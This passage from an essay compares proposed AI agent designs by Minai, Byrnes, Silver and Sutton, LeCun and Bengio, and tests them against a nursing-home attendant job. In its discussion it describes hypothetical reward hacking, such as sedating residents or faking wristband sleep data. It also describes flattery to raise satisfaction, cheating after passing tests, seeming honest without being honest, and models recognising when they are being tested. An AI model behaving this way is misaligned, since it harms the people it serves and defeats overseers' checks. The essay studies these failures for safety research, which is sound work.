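The two views are partly compatible. An assistant could have a familiar goal, such as curing a disease, and use unfamiliar concepts to pursue it. The views conflict if an unfamiliar distinction determines the assistant's goal and a full description of its character leaves that distinction out.

Researchers could test this by describing an assistant's character and known limitations as well as they can, then using the description to predict the assistant's choices in new tasks. Suppose it predicts 80% of the choices correctly. If the other 20% look like random errors, that supports the persona selection model. The description has missed something if adding an internal variable raises accuracy to 95% on tasks that weren't used to find the variable, and changing the variable changes the assistant's choices as predicted.

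The variable might still have an ordinary meaning. To find out, the researchers could ask people and other models to describe it, then give each description to someone who has not seen the data and ask them to predict when the variable will be active. If "how likely this user is to come back" predicts this well, the assistant has a motive that its character does not explain but that people can easily understand. If every description fails while the variable's effects remain stable, the variable is more likely to be a xeno-representation, although someone might still find a better description.

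It would also help to repeat the test at several stages of reward training, and on similar networks trained on different kinds of data. If such variables were common in networks trained only on radio signals but rare in those trained on human text, this would suggest that the text keeps an agent's goals familiar. If they were just as common in both, even language models would need audits that do not depend on human descriptions.

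## Choosing between human-like and unfamiliar designs

Designers could try to avoid creating an agent with goals nobody can understand by making it resemble people. Minai recommends a similar approach, in which designers borrow the architecture, drives and development of animals. He argues that the abilities required for general intelligence also make an agent dangerous. He recommends animal-like designs because an agent whose body and surroundings give it very different possibilities for action may become an *alternative intelligence*, with thoughts and values that people cannot understand. Even with an animal-like design, he expects only *bounded alignment*, in which almost everyone the agent affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, as with a well-behaved person or a trained dog.

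### Minai's argument

Minai lists safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and performance attributes, such as autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning. Even a robot attendant in a nursing home would need all the performance attributes, he says, because nobody could tell it in advance what to do in every situation. The same attributes would let it deceive, disobey and do harm, so he concludes that designers must trade safety for performance.

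This confuses what an agent can do with what it tends to do. A pharmacist knows more about poisons than most people but is no more likely to poison anyone. Some of the attributes do conflict. For example, an attendant that always obeys can't use its own judgement when a confused resident tells it to unlock the front door at night. Other attributes support each other, as when an attendant that sees better is also more reliable.

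Minai has better reasons to doubt that alignment can be perfect. A more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong, and lifelong learning could gradually weaken its original values. But these reasons don't show that every gain in ability reduces safety. To show that, someone would have to train agents that differ in one performance attribute at a time and compare, for example, how honest they are. Minai's paper is a position paper and reports no such experiment.

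Minai's case for familiar designs starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's point that people can't know what it is like to be a bat. Minai adds that people still understand why a bee stings or a spider spins a web, because all animals share drives such as avoiding danger. But an artificial agent might share none of these drives, and it could copy its own mind and never grow old.

Minai's argument supports giving an agent familiar motives much more than it supports giving it familiar senses. People have little idea how a vibrating web feels to a spider, but they can predict that the spider will go to the struggling fly. An agent that senses radio signals and avoids damage might be easier to predict than one with human-like eyes and ears that wants something no animal wants. But even an unfamiliar motive can be easy to understand, as with the agent that counts grains of sand.

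Bounded alignment is a reasonable standard for one agent but a loose one for many. If an attendant makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it makes an unacceptable one about every ten days. A million such attendants make 100,000 a day. A million copies of an agent might also make the same mistake at the same time, which a million people rarely do. Minai suggests limiting agents to a few well-understood models, like species, which would make them easier to study but also make their failures more alike. His standard limits how often an agent misbehaves but not how badly, so a designer would need a separate limit on the harm from any one failure.

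### Designs that borrow from people

AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has worked out in detail which human motives an agent might copy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the learning subsystem's goals and rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) assumes that somebody has already built an agent that learns like the human cortex, and asks what its reward should be.

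Byrnes describes four social rewards in people. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. The other two make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights, and he would leave them out of an AGI. He would not use Sympathy Reward alone, because an agent that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He intends Approval Reward to prevent this by making the agent take pride in honesty, in following norms and in respecting people's wishes.

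Byrnes argues that some strength of sympathy must lie between having no effect and overriding every other motive, though he doesn't know where. The right strength may also change as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose an agent scores a plan by multiplying the pleasure it causes by a weight $w$, then adding a number for pride. Ordinary help causes 4 units of pleasure and adds 1 for pride, so it scores $4w + 1$. Drugging people causes 100 units and subtracts 5 for pride, so it scores $100w - 5$. With $w = 0.05$, help scores 1.2 and drugging scores 0, so the agent helps. If it later discovers a drug that causes 10,000 units, drugging scores 495. To prevent this, the designer would have needed a weight below about 0.0006, or a cap on how much pleasure could count.

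The agent would need to see faces and hear voices, since its rewards depend on what people feel. Byrnes suggests letting it watch a lot of online video and talk with people whose approval the programmers have made rewarding. The programmers would also have to find the agent's internal concepts of emotions and connect them to the reward. Byrnes has several ideas for doing this but no finished method. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) offers a hypothesis about how the brain does it. So far the proposal consists of a theory of the brain and a plan, and there is no agent to test.

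In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues (2024) consider copying the brain more directly because people cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. Their roadmap includes imitating the brain's representations and architecture, building senses and movement from recordings of brains and bodies, and training existing AI systems further on brain data. Minai likes the aim but thinks detailed copies are becoming feasible only for simple animals such as fruit flies. Copying the brain's representations also would not determine what motivates the agent.

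### Designs that depart from people

Yann LeCun's design learns mainly from video and other sensor data because he thinks text carries too little information. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described an agent whose world model predicts the results of possible actions. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers permanently set part of the cost function, much as evolution built in pain and hunger. LeCun now develops world models at his company, AMI Labs.

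V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory it had never seen. The cost was the distance from a picture of the desired result, so the experiment tested the world model and not a permanent set of objectives. A built-in cost for hurting people would need a reliable way to recognise, from the agent's learned states, that somebody is hurt, a problem that Byrnes's sympathetic agent shares.

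Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to depend much less on human judgement. If a person rewards a language model by judging its answers before anyone has acted on them, the model can't discover a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure the consequences of what an agent does. A health assistant's reward could be based on the user's sleep and heart rate, and a tutor's on exam results. The agent would learn over months or years and might reason in a form unlike human language. As an example of what experience can add, they cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

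Silver and Sutton want the user, rather than the agent, to guide the choice of reward. A neural network would select and combine signals to suit the user's request, then adjust the combination when the user reported being dissatisfied. They argue that people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did much damage, though they offer no guarantee. The correction works only if the reports stay reliable, and an agent that learned to maximise satisfaction could raise it by flattering the user or hiding bad news. Silver and Sutton also hope that the time needed for real-world experiments will slow agents down, but it would not slow an agent that, like AlphaProof, learns from software.

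Both have since founded companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no pre-training and no human data, which goes further than AlphaProof did. The best results for learning from experience still come from games, proofs and other tasks with a clear score, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not move on to open-ended problems.

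Sutton and Khurram Javed's Oak Lab aims for agents that learn continually without storing data. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as still in its earliest stages. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* presents Sutton's design, in which an agent constructs a new feature of its experience, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns to carry it out and uses the result in planning. Its intermediate goals would therefore come from its own concepts, including any that people have no word for. The Decoder reports that Sutton considers the design out of reach until networks can keep learning without forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls the forgetting "totally curable".

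### An agent's work without an agent's goals

Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI* is meant to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to general-purpose agents and as a guardrail for any that people build anyway. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a model that imitates human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for gaining people's approval favours answers that steer them.

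The proposed *Predictor* receives statements in language, mathematics or code and estimates the probability that other statements are true. Most of its training data record who said what. It treats "the landlord said that the boiler is safe" as a fact, but has to estimate the probability that "the boiler is safe" is true. This should keep it from repeating the landlord's claim or adopting the landlord's interests. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, takes any actions.

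The code also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by some threshold or more. With a threshold of 0.5, the code withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the log-odds rise by 1.1. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41, even though this answer adds fifty times as much risk. Designers would need a lower threshold wherever the chance of harm is already high.

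The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. If $C$ could be a billion, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would be no help. Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small, since serious harm would usually take many coordinated wrong answers and training never rewards the harm itself. This expectation rests on argument rather than measurement. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

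LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This contradicts Minai less directly than it seems to, because the Predictor lacks two attributes on his list, autonomy and self-motivation. It suggests that those two attributes cause much of the conflict, and that a designer could keep them out of the most knowledgeable part of a system.

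Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into statements must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

### What resemblance leaves out

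Byrnes would copy only some human drives, because an agent should not inherit things such as bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. But an agent with only some of our drives may lack whatever restrains them in people. People grow up slowly, in a human body and culture, among others who are about as powerful as they are. A very powerful agent with the same drives might behave as a person would if they couldn't be caught.

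Byrnes takes this worry seriously, because when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught. But he also worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, and annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right, so he concludes that he takes pride in honesty itself. People can even care how a cartoon character would judge them, and they cannot gain its approval by manipulating it. One person's introspection is weak evidence about people in general and even weaker evidence about machines. Byrnes concludes only that such motives could survive great differences in power if the agent is set up the right way.

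Familiar behaviour can also lead people to trust an agent too soon. Suppose 80% of kind nurses and 20% of unkind ones would hold a frightened resident's hand. Seeing a nurse do this quadruples the odds that the nurse is kind. But if training for approval has taught an artificial attendant to hold hands whether or not it has any concern for the resident, the gesture is no evidence of concern. Byrnes makes a similar point about honesty. He thinks being honest is harder to learn than seeming honest, because people react to how an agent seems.

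The best argument for a human-like design is that people have a better idea of what could go wrong with it. They know a great deal about flattery, jealousy and the effects of power, and they can test an agent for all of these. They have no similar list of faults to test for when an agent's motives are new. This is a good reason to prefer human-like motives when the alternative is equally hard to test, but the tests are still necessary.

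### Four questions about one job

The designs are easier to compare on a single job, such as helping nursing-home residents sleep and noticing if a resident is in trouble at night. In the table, "evidence" means somebody has tested a system of this kind, and "argument" means the answer depends on reasoning about the design.

| | Do its channels carry what the job needs? | Can people match its concepts to theirs? | Does its construction reveal its motivation? | Can experiments check its goals? |
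|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's agent with social drives | Probably, with cameras and microphones (argument) | It needs matching concepts of feelings, with no finished method for finding them (argument) | It reveals the reward but not the learned motives (argument) | Partly, but not safely for great power (argument) |
| Silver and Sutton's agent | Yes, for whatever its sensors measure (argument) | Less reliably than for an agent trained on human text (argument) | It reveals the signals but not the learned goals (argument) | Yes, but later learning could change them (argument) |
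| Bengio's Predictor | Only if someone turns the readings into statements (argument) | Yes, where language can express them (argument) | Yes, if the theorem's assumptions hold (argument) | Partly, by looking for coordinated errors (argument) |
| Current language model agent | Often, but the format matters (evidence) | Partly (evidence) | No (evidence) | Partly, unless it recognises the test (evidence) |

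All the evidence is in the last row because only the language model agent exists in roughly the form discussed here. The comparison is unfair to it because researchers have had years to find its faults but little chance to find those of the other designs.

Silver and Sutton's attendant might receive a reward when residents' wristbands record sleep. It could then learn to sedate the residents, or to put the wristbands on something motionless. Testers could give it a way to make a wristband record sleep while the resident was awake, and see whether it did so. But an agent that keeps learning could pass the test and learn to cheat later, so testers would have to repeat the test for as long as the attendant worked there.

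Byrnes's attendant would have a reason not to sedate anyone if it expected the residents and nurses to disapprove. Testers could train some copies with Approval Reward and others without it, then give both a chance to use a sedative that nobody would detect. If the first group refused and the second did not, that would be good evidence that Approval Reward works at this level of power. It would be much weaker evidence for an agent that could control the whole nursing home.

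The Predictor could estimate the effects of sedatives but would not give them. Testers would look for errors that all made the same harmful action seem safe, which would be much more worrying than scattered errors. Bengio and colleagues admit that their main training requirement is difficult to check from behaviour alone, and that the Predictor could have beliefs it cannot put into words.

Researchers can already change a language model's beliefs about its grader or alter its internal states. But in a study listed on LawZero's research page, models with 8 to 32 billion weights could identify which sentence researchers had disturbed in the models' internal states, often with perfect accuracy. A model could therefore detect from such an experiment that it was being tested.

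A nursing home could also combine designs by having the Predictor check every action that Silver and Sutton's attendant proposed. But if the attendant proposed waking a resident because of a pattern in her breathing that has no name, the Predictor would have to judge the action without being given the reason. It might then block a rescue or approve a pointless disturbance. To avoid this, someone would first have to express the attendant's unfamiliar concept as a statement, which is hardest to do for the agents that most need checking.
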